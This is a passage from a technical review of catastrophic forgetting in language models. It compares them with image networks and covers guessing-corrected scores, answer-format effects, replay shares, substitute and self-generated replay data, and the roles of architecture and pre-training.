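They also tested a remedy that takes little compute: averaging a model's weights from before and after training. Averaging made Qwen2.5-Coder worse, and it left OpenThinker3 often repeating words without ever giving an answer, but it slightly improved the first OpenThinker model. The 2026 version suggests that averaging works only when training has changed the weights by a small amount. The change was about 87% of the size of the original weights in Qwen2.5-Coder and 20% in OpenThinker3, but 1.8% in OpenThinker.

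These results describe common practice and don't show that sequential training is safe, so the low and high figures can both be right. Developers would probably hold back a model whose general scores had collapsed. They can also mix broad data into each stage, as Scialom and colleagues did with T0, whereas Luo and colleagues deliberately left such data out.

### Why larger models seemed to forget more

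The correction for guessing changes one of the best-known findings of Luo and colleagues. They measured forgetting with FG, the average fall in score as a share of the starting score, and reported that larger BLOOMZ models forgot more. They did not correct the MMLU scores they published for guessing. The last column of this table is a new calculation that applies the formula (4a − 1)/3 to those scores and sets negative results to zero.

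| Size of BLOOMZ, in weights | MMLU score, before → after | FG | Answers known, corrected for guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 | 9.5 | 2.9% → 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 | 10.7 | 5.0% → 0% |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 | 14.6 | 6.7% → 0% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 18.4 | 10.8% → 0.8% |

The smallest model lost all of its score above chance, and the largest lost about 93%. FG still makes the largest model look almost twice as forgetful as the smallest, because most of the smallest model's starting score came from random guessing, which forgetting can't reduce. Luo and colleagues themselves point out that all the models end up close to random guessing and that the larger ones started higher.

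In absolute terms, the largest model did lose more, about 10% of the answers against 3%. But we cannot tell from this test whether size makes knowledge more fragile, since none of the models had much left to lose at the end. We would need to test models that stay well above 25%. The correction also makes the overall finding worse, because a fall from 33% to 26% means that the model lost almost all of its measurable knowledge. For comparison, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 above lost 8.2 percentage points of the 58.6% of questions it had known, or about a seventh.

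Some of the scores also suggest that lost knowledge isn't the only cause. Another model in the study, mT0 with 3.7 billion weights, fell from 31.0% to 20.1% on MMLU. A model that had forgotten every answer should still get about 25% by guessing. One that scores well below that probably has some other fault, such as a preference for particular answer letters.

Image benchmarks have a different problem with chance. On Split CIFAR-100 without task labels, a network chooses among ten classes after the first task and a hundred after the last, so the accuracy of random guessing falls from 10% to 1%. Part of the measured drop in accuracy therefore comes from the harder choice, not from forgetting. But lucky guesses add almost nothing to the final score when there are a hundred classes, so a correction like this one would hardly change it.

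### Answers that a program cannot read

An image classifier always answers in a valid format, because it has one output for each class and its answer is the class with the highest output. A language model that replies in the wrong format may be marked wrong even though it can still work out the right answer, as probably happened with the central bank statements in TRACE.

Harmon and colleagues found several examples of models answering in an unexpected format. A model trained on code may answer a question about who was president of the United States and then go on to write a program, sometimes with the answer inside it. Another model, when the options in a multiple-choice question were numbers, gave the number instead of the letter. Forgetting in the code models appeared large when the researchers used a plain chat prompt, but much of it disappeared when they put a few worked examples before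 each question to show the format.

The 2026 version also used a second language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to extract the answers from the replies. This reduced the apparent forgetting of the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, and left the overall trends the same. The second model could see the correct answers, which may have made some scores too high. The figures in the table of training stages come from the 2025 version, which lacked this check, and the highest of them may partly reflect unreadable answers rather than forgetting.

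Scoring methods may also have affected which abilities looked fragile on TRACE. For MMLU, BoolQ and PIQA, Wang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, so it could not fail by writing badly. For GSM8K and the reasoning test BBH, the model had to write out its working and reach an answer that matched the reference exactly. When the researchers trained all the weights, the largest losses were on GSM8K and some on BBH were also large, while BoolQ and PIQA scores hardly fell. Maths may be more fragile than common sense, but these tests can't separate that from the difference in scoring. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because scores on TyDiQA, which also needs written answers, rose in the same runs. When the researchers used LoRA instead, BoolQ scores fell by 11 to 17 points in four of the five models.

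TRACE's own tasks have similar inconsistencies. The classification tasks require an exact match, but according to *SAE-FD*, the scoring program checks only the first character of a reply to a science question. "B, because metals conduct heat" therefore gets full marks, while "The answer is B" gets none. Code completion is scored by the number of character edits needed to turn the model's line into the reference, so a line that doesn't run can still earn most of the marks. The benchmark's final average combines all of these scores.

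Free text is even harder to score. Luo and colleagues scored headlines with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a text shares with a reference. In one of their examples, the model has to write a headline containing "computer" for a story about two firms that agreed to sell supercomputers together. The reference is "NEC UNK in computer sales tie-up", where UNK stands for a name missing from the data. The headline "Two computer companies agree to market supercomputers jointly" would be a good answer but shares only one word with the reference. A model's score can therefore rise because it has learned the reference's style, and fall because it later learns a different style.

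Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called CapTrack that measures such changes in style and behaviour directly. They applied it to models with up to 80 billion weights and found marked changes in robustness and default behaviour, as well as lost knowledge. Instruction tuning caused the largest changes. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, caused smaller ones and sometimes restored part of what had been lost. Whether a change in default behaviour counts as forgetting depends on what the developer wanted, since instruction tuning is supposed to change how a model responds.

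## How do the data streams differ, and can old data be replayed?

In most image benchmarks, classes arrive in separate batches of equal size and never come back. In text, tasks overlap and sometimes contradict each other, the boundaries between them may be unclear, and a model should replace some old facts because the world has changed. Replay still works under these conditions, and with enough old data, language models can come about as close to the performance of joint training as image networks do, or closer. But a language model's old data can run to trillions of tokens and is often unpublished, which makes replay difficult.

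### Tidy tasks and untidy text

In Split CIFAR-100, every class has the same number of images, the researcher knows when each task ends and the next begins, and correct labels stay correct. According to Ke and Liu, image research has almost always used the task-incremental and class-incremental settings, whereas many text problems are domain-incremental, because a model that generates its answers as text uses the same vocabulary for every task.

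When tasks share one vocabulary, learning one can improve performance on another, because words usually mean the same thing in both. But tasks can also conflict. Saying that a product "sucks" is praise for a vacuum cleaner and criticism of anything else. According to Ke and Liu, a model can manage without a task label when the tasks are so similar that they rarely conflict, when they are so different that the input reveals the task, or when replay is strong. The hard cases are texts that look alike but need different answers in different tasks.

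Some methods from computer vision also need to know where one task ends. At that point, EWC records the trained weights and how important each one is, and HAT starts a new set of gates. Ke and Liu describe streams with blurry boundaries, in which examples of several tasks arrive mixed together. EWC has no obvious point at which to record the weights in such a stream, but some of the old material keeps returning without being replayed.

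The order of the tasks can greatly affect how much a model forgets. *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, working out who did what to whom in a sentence, and tracking what a customer wants in a conversation. It tested all six possible orders. Without protection against forgetting, the final average score ranged from 24.7 to 62.9, so testing a single order isn't enough to measure forgetting. With replay, the score stayed between 78.4 and 80.7.

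### Facts that are rare or out of date

A language model has to store an enormous number of facts, many of which appear only a few times in its training data. Facts are also hard to preserve through replay because, as Harmon and colleagues point out, remembering one does not make up for forgetting another. Replaying fifty pictures of apples can help a network retain what apples have in common, but replaying fifty facts may not help it retain an unrelated one.

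New facts can also replace old ones. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on repeated statements of 20 invented facts, one fact after another. For the facts on which the model then failed every question, 225 of its 327 wrong answers (68.8%) contained material from a fact it had learned later. An image classifier without protection against forgetting makes a similar mistake when it assigns old images to the newest classes.

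Every method described so far treats the old answer as the right one, but facts change. A model that still names last year's prime minister would do well on a test of old knowledge and mislead its users. *TemporalWiki* (2022) introduced a benchmark for this problem that automatically generates training texts and test questions from monthly snapshots of Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. *Carpe Diem* (2023) used changing Wikipedia articles to test question answering. After further training, the models forgot old knowledge, and they also kept outdated facts or did not learn the new versions. Numbers and dates were especially hard to update. The paper's explanation is that the new text produces too small a gradient to remove the old value.

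### Eleven years of web pages

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind. It uses 114 monthly collections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024 and providing up to 2.9 trillion tokens for training. A model with 3 billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from the earliest month, then on about 2.9 billion tokens from each of the other 113 months, one month at a time.

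The researchers measured loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, averaged over a text. From this they subtracted the loss of a reference model that had trained on all the months together. The table shows the average difference on months before the latest one the model had trained on, and on that latest month itself. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means that the model gives the right token a probability about 8% lower than the reference does. (Scores below zero are possible, partly because the reference model saw only half as many tokens.)

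| Training | Older months | Latest month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, half of each month's training | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, an equal share for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Half replay, with a learning rate that falls from month to month | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

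Using old data for half of the training removed about nine tenths of the gap on older months but made the model slightly worse on the latest one. EWC removed a third of the gap, and LwF removed none. Giving every month an equal share of the training preserved performance on older months slightly better, but by the end it left less than 1% of the training for new text, so the model learned the latest month much less well.

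The best continual run used 440 billion tokens. The seven models retrained from scratch together used 1.16 trillion, or 2.6 times as many, and did no better overall. This comparison somewhat favors continual learning, because all the retrained models except the first were trained on fewer tokens than the continual model had been by the same date, and the last was trained on only half as many. When Li and colleagues trained both on the same number of tokens, retraining had an advantage.

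Replay helped with some subjects but not all. On maths questions from an online forum, half replay cut the gap on older material from 0.048 to zero. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library, it worsened the score from −0.020 to 0.020, and equal shares worsened it further, to 0.106. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so pages from 2013 cannot mention it. Replay did help with NumPy, a library that dates from 1995. A developer who replays all old data equally therefore uses some of the training on text that is no longer useful.

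Models without replay did almost as well as models with it on Wikipedia facts that had not changed. Scores for a given month's facts often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's pages. Li and colleagues suggest that later web pages still contain most of the old facts, so the model keeps training on them. A real stream of text can be easier in this respect than image benchmarks such as Split CIFAR-100, which are designed so that a class never returns once its task is over.

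The forgetting also hardly showed in scores on 22 standard tests. The final model averaged 49.6% without replay and 50.1% with half replay, while the model that had seen only the first month averaged 48.5%. Loss on old web pages can reveal changes that these tests miss, but some of those changes, such as in the formatting of pages from 2014, may not matter.

### How much old data is enough?

Replay in computer vision usually draws on a small store of old images, which the network sees again and again. In Split CIFAR-100, for example, a store of fifty images per class holds a tenth of the training data. A developer with access to a language model's original data has enough to draw a fresh sample each time. Training time limits how much of it can be replayed, so the important figure is the share of training that goes to old text.

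In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of mostly English text from a collection called the Pile. They then trained it on another 200 billion tokens, mixing German web pages with a different share of the old text in each run. The total stayed fixed, so each old token replaced a German one. The model's loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the German training. The third column of the table is a new calculation from the published losses.

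| Share of old data | Loss on the Pile | Forgetting avoided | Loss on German |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.56 | – | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 53% | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 71% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 79% | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 88% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 95% | 1.22 |
| Joint training on 500 billion tokens | 2.26 | – | 1.25 |

Without replay, the loss on old text rose by 1.39, so the model gave the right token only about a quarter of the probability it had given before. Replaying 1% old data avoided half of this rise, and the model still learned German almost as well. Each further gain needed much more replay. With 25% replay, the average of the losses on old text and German was 1.75, the same as for joint training. On a set of English tests, the model scored 34.0% before the German training, 29.2% after training without replay and 32.5% after training with 25% replay.

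Replay fell further short of joint training on Split CIFAR-100, where it finished 8 to 12 points behind. The measures are too different for a precise comparison, and the vision methods could keep only a small amount of old data. Still, the language model result makes it unlikely that these models forget because replay works poorly on text.

Less replay is enough when the new text resembles the old. In a second experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues continued training on SlimPajama, a newer collection that is also in English and draws on many of the same kinds of source. A model with 10 billion weights forgot 0.23 without replay and 0.04 with 5% replay, and it learned the new collection equally well either way. They also describe how DeepSeek used 30% replay when it trained DeepSeek-V2 on a further 6 trillion tokens. The model became much better at programming and kept most of its ability with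 ordinary language, but the replay amounted to 1.8 trillion old tokens, which is a large training run in itself.

Some researchers recommend much smaller shares. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, in 1,500 runs with up to 5% of old data. They found that the loss on old data after fine-tuning closely follows the formula

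L = L₀ + A·D^β / [(1 + B·p)·N]^α + E,

where L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of weights and p is the share of old data. The other letters are constants, fitted separately for each kind of text.

In this formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a 1% share of old data (p = 0.01) has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by 6.4. It cuts the middle term, which is most of the forgetting, to a quarter of its value without replay. By the same calculation, the term falls to about half for Wikipedia, which is close to the old data, and to less than 4% for mathematics problems, which are very unlike it. The constant E, usually 0.05 or 0.06, stays the same whatever the share of old data.

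Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay is enough to prevent forgetting, but it prevented only half of the forgetting when Ibrahim and colleagues trained on German. The amount of new text probably explains much of the difference, since Bethune's fine-tuning sets had at most 30 million tokens and the German training used 200 billion. In the formula, a hundred times more new text makes the middle term about four times larger for scientific papers. Studies also define the percentage differently, and the "1% replay" that protected T0 made up about a third of its training examples.

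Developers want to know the right share of new text before they pay for a long training run. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) defines a critical mixture ratio, the largest share of new text that a model can train on before its loss on general text rises too much. *D-CPT Law* (2024) gives a formula that uses limited training runs to predict the loss on both general and specialised text for any mixture. Both assume that the share stays the same throughout training.

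*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the share of old data in each batch as the model forgets. At each step, it draws candidate texts from the old and new data and scores each one. An old text's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss before the new training began, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new text's score is the model's current loss on it minus the loss of a specialist model trained only on the new data, which measures how much there is still to learn. The highest-scoring texts go into the next batch. For example, if the loss on an old text has risen from 1.5 to 1.9, and the loss on a new text is 2.0 compared with the specialist's 1.7, the scores are 0.4 and 0.3, so the old text takes priority. At the start, the model has forgotten nothing and every old text scores zero, so it trains mainly on new data.

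They tested this on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, a model with 12 billion weights from NVIDIA, which has released pre-training data. On legal texts, the method learned as much as replay with a fixed 10% share of old data and reduced forgetting from 0.125 to 0.071. The average drop in scores on a set of ability tests shrank from 6.7 points to 4.9. In a run on German, the share of old data settled at 24% overall without anyone choosing it. Fixed replay had lowered forgetting by similar amounts across subjects, so the subjects most forgotten without replay were still the most forgotten with it. The new method gave these subjects more of the training and the stable ones less. It takes more compute than fixed replay, even with the same number of training tokens, because someone must first train the specialist and the model must score twice as many texts as it trains on.

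### Replay when new data is scarce

New text was plentiful in these experiments, so replay reduced the time spent training on it. When new text is scarce, replay takes the place of repeating the same new examples and can improve performance on the new task.

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They mixed web text into the final stage and removed the same amount from the earlier stage. With the best share of web text, the models learned as much as they would have from ordinary fine-tuning on 1.09 times as much code, and in the best case on 1.87 times as much new data. The benefit was largest when pre-training included nothing like the new data.

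Two other studies found signs of the same effect. Bethune and colleagues found that when new text was scarce, a little old data could lower the loss on the new text because the model overfitted less. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 99 million weights trained on English, then French, then German. Using 25% replay lowered its final loss from 4.70 to 4.03 on English and from 2.60 to 2.27 on German, the newest language. With 50% replay, the English loss fell further to 3.60, but the German loss rose slightly to 2.36.

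### Substitutes for unpublished data

Most companies that release a model's weights do not release the text it trained on. Even a developer who had the data may no longer be allowed to keep it. Chen and colleagues mention privacy as a problem for any method that stores old examples, and Li and colleagues point out that old data may expire and have to be removed. One solution is to replay similar public text instead.

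Kotha and Liang tested substitute data on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, whose training data Meta has not published. They trained the model on 200 million tokens of Basque and replayed text from SlimPajama, a public collection, in place of Meta's data. Accuracy on a Basque reasoning test was 2% higher than after training on Basque alone. They did not report whether the model kept its other abilities, so the result shows only that substitute data can help with the new task.

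Thede and colleagues also measured forgetting when they trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on legal texts, replaying the data released for Nemotron as a substitute for Qwen's own. At the same level of new learning, forgetting was 0.075 with a fixed 10% share of replayed data and 0.031 with their method. But these figures measure loss on general text like the replayed data, which Qwen may never have trained on. Their method had a smaller advantage over the fixed share on tests of Qwen's abilities. They attribute this to the substitute text being a poor guide to what Qwen was losing. Even so, their method reduced the loss of abilities by 60% compared with no replay.

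Replaying substitute data can also make forgetting worse. When Marek and colleagues taught their Llama model to write Verilog, they replayed public text collected for another model, OLMo 3. With the ordinary next-token loss, this caused more forgetting than using no replay. A likely reason is that the text was new to Llama, so the model had to learn two unfamiliar collections instead of one.

They avoided the problem by changing what the model had to do with the substitute text. For each position in it, let p(w) be the probability that the original model gives to the word w, and q(w) the probability that the model in training gives to it. The penalty at that position is

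Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / q(w)],

summed over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The model therefore doesn't have to learn the substitute text. It only has to keep making the same predictions about it as before. With this penalty, forgetting almost disappeared.

LwF also penalises changes in a network's outputs, but only on the new data, so a model's predictions can still change a great deal on text it is no longer trained on. This may be why LwF had no effect on the web pages in TiC-LM, while the penalty used with Llama did work. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the strength of the penalty.

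### Text that the model writes itself

A language model can also write its own replay data. An image classifier can't, because it only turns images into labels and would need a separate network to produce new images. Sun and colleagues were among the first to use this idea for a series of different language tasks. They trained GPT-2 to answer questions and to write examples containing a context, a question and an answer. Before each new task, they had the model write examples of the earlier tasks and mixed these with the new training data.

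Earlier tasks can nearly disappear from training if the model writes examples without being told which task they should belong to. Suppose the generated examples amount to 1% of the new data each time. The first task then makes up about 1% of the training for the second task but only about 0.01% of the training for the third, because most of the generated examples now come from the second. Sun and colleagues fixed this by giving each task its own opening marker, so that the model could write equal numbers of examples for each.

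Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, applied the idea to Llama-2 with 7 billion weights. Their method has three steps:

1. The original model sees two examples of an old task and writes new ones like them.
2. The most recently trained model rewrites the answers, since it knows the task better.
3. A program sorts the results into 20 groups of similar examples and keeps the most typical ones from each.

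The original model does the writing because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt. The table compares the final average scores in the two studies. The scores are on different scales, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Training | Sun and colleagues, GPT-2, three tasks | Huang and colleagues, Llama-2, five tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 39.3 | 19.0 |
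| Replay of a few real examples | 79.4 (5%) | 49.7 (1%) |
| Replay of more real examples | 81.0 (20%) | 50.3 (10%) |
| Replay of generated examples | 79.7 (20%) | 52.2 |
| Joint training | 81.5 | 53.1 |

Generated examples did almost as well as real ones for GPT-2 and slightly better for Llama-2. In the same test with GPT-2, EWC scored only 47.0. For Llama-2, backward transfer was −42.4 without replay, −4.0 with 1% of the real data and −0.8 with generated data. Huang and colleagues still used 1% of the real data from each old task as examples for the model to imitate, although they suggest that people could write these by hand.

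Each task had 2,000 training examples, so replaying 1% meant replaying just 20 real examples per task. This prevented nine tenths of the measured forgetting, even though 20 examples can hardly teach a model to translate or summarise. Replaying them probably got the model to produce the kind of answer each task needed again, which suggests that much of the ability was still there.

Generating examples of a known task is easier than recreating everything a model learned in pre-training. Marek and colleagues attempted the harder task by giving the instruction-tuned Llama model only the marker that normally begins a text and letting it continue. It produced the openings of a medical article, an essay about Cinderella and a computer program, much like the varied text that must have been in its pre-training data. With the KL penalty, this generated text protected the model as well as the public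 substitute did. In their experiments with a small model whose original data they had, generated text worked as well as the original data.

Self-generated text also avoids the harm that substitute text can do, because its words follow the original model's probabilities. On average, the next-token loss on this text equals the KL divergence between the old and new predictions plus a constant, so learning to predict the text means keeping the old predictions.

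Ke and Liu report that language models had difficulty generating good examples for some tasks, such as summarisation. Self-generated replay probably also protects rare facts poorly, because a random sample of a model's writing will seldom mention any particular one. Marek and colleagues measured retention with loss on general text and tests of general knowledge and science, so their results don't show how well rare facts are retained.

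### Adding a language without the old data

In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) studied adding Swahili, Urdu or Galician to Llama 3.1, which officially supports eight languages, without replay, using only text in the new language. They argue that replay is impossible when the original data is unpublished, and that even with public substitutes it would be very expensive for a model like Google's Gemma 3, which covers more than 140 languages.

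They trained the model on each new language separately, using about 1.2 billion tokens per language. The table shows XCOPA scores after the Swahili training. XCOPA tests everyday reasoning by having the model choose between two answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training on Swahili | English | Spanish | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 87.0 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights | 72.0 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
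| First and last layers only | 83.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
| LoRA in all layers | 88.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| LoRA in the first ten and last two layers | 87.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

Training all the weights raised the Swahili score by 12 points and lowered the Spanish score by 24. After the Urdu training, the Spanish score fell to 50.2%, no better than guessing. LoRA caused much less forgetting and taught the model almost as much Swahili. In the maths experiment by Marek and colleagues, however, LoRA learned less and forgot more, so its effect must depend on the data and the training settings.

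The last row of the table shows LayRA, the method Owodunni and Kumar propose. It builds on evidence that multilingual models represent text in its own language in their early layers, process it mostly in English in the middle layers, and return to the original language in the final ones. LayRA leaves the middle layers unchanged, which should protect what the languages share. Across all their tests, it gave the best balance between old and new languages, but its lead over ordinary LoRA was often small, and it still lost almost 12 points in Spanish after the Swahili training.

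To add two languages, Owodunni and Kumar trained a separate copy of the model on each and averaged the weights. With Swahili and Galician, the averaged model scored 78.8% in Spanish, compared with about 75% when the same model learned the two languages one after the other. But the averaged model scored 58.2% in Swahili, only three points above the original model.

Owodunni and Kumar did not try replaying public or self-generated text. Both are possible with Llama 3.1, and a small share of either might have preserved much of the model's Spanish. Repeating the Swahili training with 5% or 10% of such text mixed in would show how much of this forgetting was due to the missing data.

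## Do architecture, pre-training and scale explain the gap?

Architecture explains little of the gap between the two fields. In both, models usually forget newly learned tasks less when they are pre-trained or larger, so pre-training and size don't explain why language models do worse. But pre-trained image networks can also lose much of what they learned in pre-training, and image benchmarks rarely test for that.

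### Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks

Older language systems were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Image systems were mostly convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across their input. In *Does an LSTM forget more than a CNN?*, Arora, Rahimi and Baldwin (2019) trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, and CNNs on the same four text tasks, one after another: sorting questions by type, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, rating film reviews and spotting ungrammatical sentences.

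They rescaled each score so that 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best published result. Forgetting is the share of each task's score that the network has lost by the end, summed over the tasks. A total of 3 means that the network has lost everything it learned on the three earlier tasks. The table shows the totals for one task order. ELMo is a pre-trained language model that supplies features for each word.

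| Network | CNN | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 0.71 | 1.52 |
| Two layers | 1.51 | 2.23 |
| Three layers | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| One layer on top of ELMo, ELMo frozen | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| One layer on top of ELMo, ELMo trained too | 1.90 | 2.63 |

With one layer, the LSTM forgot twice as much as the CNN. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to max-pooling, which keeps only each filter's strongest response to a text. Training then changes the network only through the positions that produced those responses, so different tasks can use different paths through it. But when they replaced max-pooling with an average, the CNN's total forgetting rose only to 0.97, about a third of the way to the LSTM's. With three layers, the two networks forgot equally.

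Freezing ELMo affected forgetting much more than the choice of network did. Training ELMo along with the rest of the model caused more forgetting than using no pre-trained model, perhaps because the learning rate of 0.001 was too high for a pre-trained network.

Both fields now rely heavily on transformers, which can forget more than CNNs when learning from images. *Improving Vision Transformers for Incremental Learning* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the CNN in a class-incremental method, ResNet-18, with a small vision transformer, without pre-training. The transformer learned 50 classes of photographs, then ten more in each of five steps. Its average accuracy was 10.45 percentage points lower than ResNet-18's. After the first step, it mistook 20.5% of the old images for new classes, compared with 11.2% for ResNet-18.

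Most of the accuracy loss came from how Yu and colleagues trained the transformer. It was already behind on the first 50 classes, and doubling its initial training from 400 passes to 800 recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy. They then gave it a convolutional first stage, a higher learning rate for the classifier and extra training on equal numbers of old and new images. With these changes, it beat ResNet-18.

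Other comparisons also show no consistent difference between transformers and CNNs. *Effects of Architectures on Continual Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested networks that assign a class to every pixel, with new classes added over time. The transformer Swin forgot less than the CNN ResNet-50, but another transformer, MiT, forgot more. ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, did best.

Transformers have no built-in protection against forgetting either. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT and ALBERT from scratch on three sets of small logic puzzles in turn. ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, learned the later sets faster. But after each new set, both models scored nearly 0% on the earlier ones, and models of almost every size tested forgot completely.

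### Pre-trained image networks of different sizes

Pre-training makes a larger and more consistent difference. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, pre-trained three vision transformers and five ResNets on the 14 million labelled images of ImageNet-21k. They next trained all the weights on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They tried several learning rates for each network and tracked its accuracy on both tasks, which shows how accurate the network can remain on the first task at a given accuracy on the second.

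The smallest transformer, with 5.7 million weights, lost about 6.5 points on the first task, while the largest, with 86.7 million, lost less than half a point. A ResNet-18 in an earlier study lost almost 40 points without protection, 20 with EWC and 5 with replay. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the largest transformer lost an average of 1.8 points per task. Pre-trained ResNets also improved with size, as did both kinds of network in a domain-incremental test with a single output layer.

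Ramasesh and colleagues checked whether the pre-trained networks forgot less only because they had learned the first task better. They stopped training the pre-trained ResNets on that task early, so that their performance on it matched that of ResNets trained from scratch. The pre-trained ResNets still forgot much less. Among the networks trained from scratch, the larger ones forgot about as much as the smaller ones.

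The pre-trained features also overlapped less between classes. To measure the overlap between two classes, the researchers summed the squared dot products of every feature vector from one class with every feature vector from the other. They divided this by the geometric mean of the same sums within each class, so 0 means the two classes' features are at right angles. Between classes from different tasks, the average was 0.907 for a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and 0.466 for a pre-trained one. In the toy model, a smaller overlap between inputs means less damage to the old answer, so the lower overlap is a plausible partial explanation.

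They also fine-tuned language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights on film reviews and then Wikipedia. The larger models achieved a better combination of accuracy on the two. This is weaker evidence because larger models predict text better anyway.

### Testing vision models on what they knew before

Most of these results cover only tasks that the network learned after pre-training, so they may not contradict the language studies, although they seem to. Ramasesh and colleagues also tested knowledge from pre-training by measuring accuracy on ImageNet-21k before and after fine-tuning on other images.

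| Network | Millions of weights | After pre-training | After CIFAR-10 | After SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-26 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.01 |
| ResNet-200 | 62.6 | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |
| Smallest transformer | 5.7 | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Largest transformer | 86.7 | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |

The best network in the study hardly forgot its first CIFAR-10 task, but it lost more than a third of its ImageNet accuracy when it trained on house numbers. The ResNets lost almost all of theirs. The transformers kept more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if transformers were the reason language models forget.

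House numbers look very different from most ImageNet photographs. A classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-101 scored only 38% on them, while training the whole network raised this to 90%, so the network had to change its features a lot. CIFAR-10 required less change and caused less forgetting. Language model developers often need large changes too, because they train a model further to teach it something it does badly.

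### Continued pre-training on text and images

In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision* (2022), Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues used the same procedure on language and vision models. They continued a model's pre-training on five batches of new data, one after another, with no protection against forgetting. Then they fine-tuned the model on a control task that had little to do with the new data, and compared its score with the original model's score after the same fine-tuning.

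The text models, RoBERTa and BERT, trained on scientific abstracts by filling in hidden words. This is self-supervised training, which needs no human labels. The image models trained on pictures of plants and animals. BEiT filled in hidden patches, while ViT (a vision transformer) and ResNet-101 learned to predict labels. The table shows accuracy on the control task before and after the five batches. For the last two columns, the researchers froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its features.

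| Model and type of training | Control task | Fine-tuned, before → after | Frozen, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, hidden words | Sentiment of tweets | 93.4 → 92.9 | 60.1 → 58.1 |
| BERT, hidden words | Whether a sentence answers a question | 90.4 → 90.0 | 77.9 → 73.4 |
| BEiT, hidden patches | 50 objects (CORe50) | 90.2 → 86.5 | 52.8 → 52.5 |
| ViT, labels | 50 objects (CORe50) | 90.6 → 77.4 | 91.9 → 48.3 |
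| ResNet-101, labels | 50 objects (CORe50) | 94.7 → 74.4 | 82.5 → 22.0 |

BEiT and ViT are both image transformers, yet ViT lost 13 points and BEiT lost less than 4. Cossu and colleagues conclude that the type of training matters most and that architecture hardly matters. They compared each layer's features with those of the original model and found that the lower layers had changed little in any model, but the upper layers had changed much more in ViT and ResNet than in BEiT.

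A likely reason is that a network learning to label a new set of species needs only the features that tell those species apart, so training can overwrite the rest. A model learning to fill in missing words or patches continues to need a broad set of features because it has to predict all kinds of content.

However, the vision half of the experiment did not measure how much the image models learned from the new pictures, and a model that learns little also forgets little. BEiT's frozen features were also poor to begin with. Size may matter too. A ViT with twice as many layers lost 5 points instead of 13, although its training was unstable.

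If self-supervised training protects a model from forgetting, continued pre-training should help language models. But the test of this is lenient, because it retrains the model on the control task before scoring it. Even so, when RoBERTa and BERT were tested on ten further text tasks, with a simple classifier for each, they scored lower than before in 19 of 20 cases, by up to 4.4 points. Marek and colleagues allowed no retraining, and their model became clearly worse at predicting its old text.

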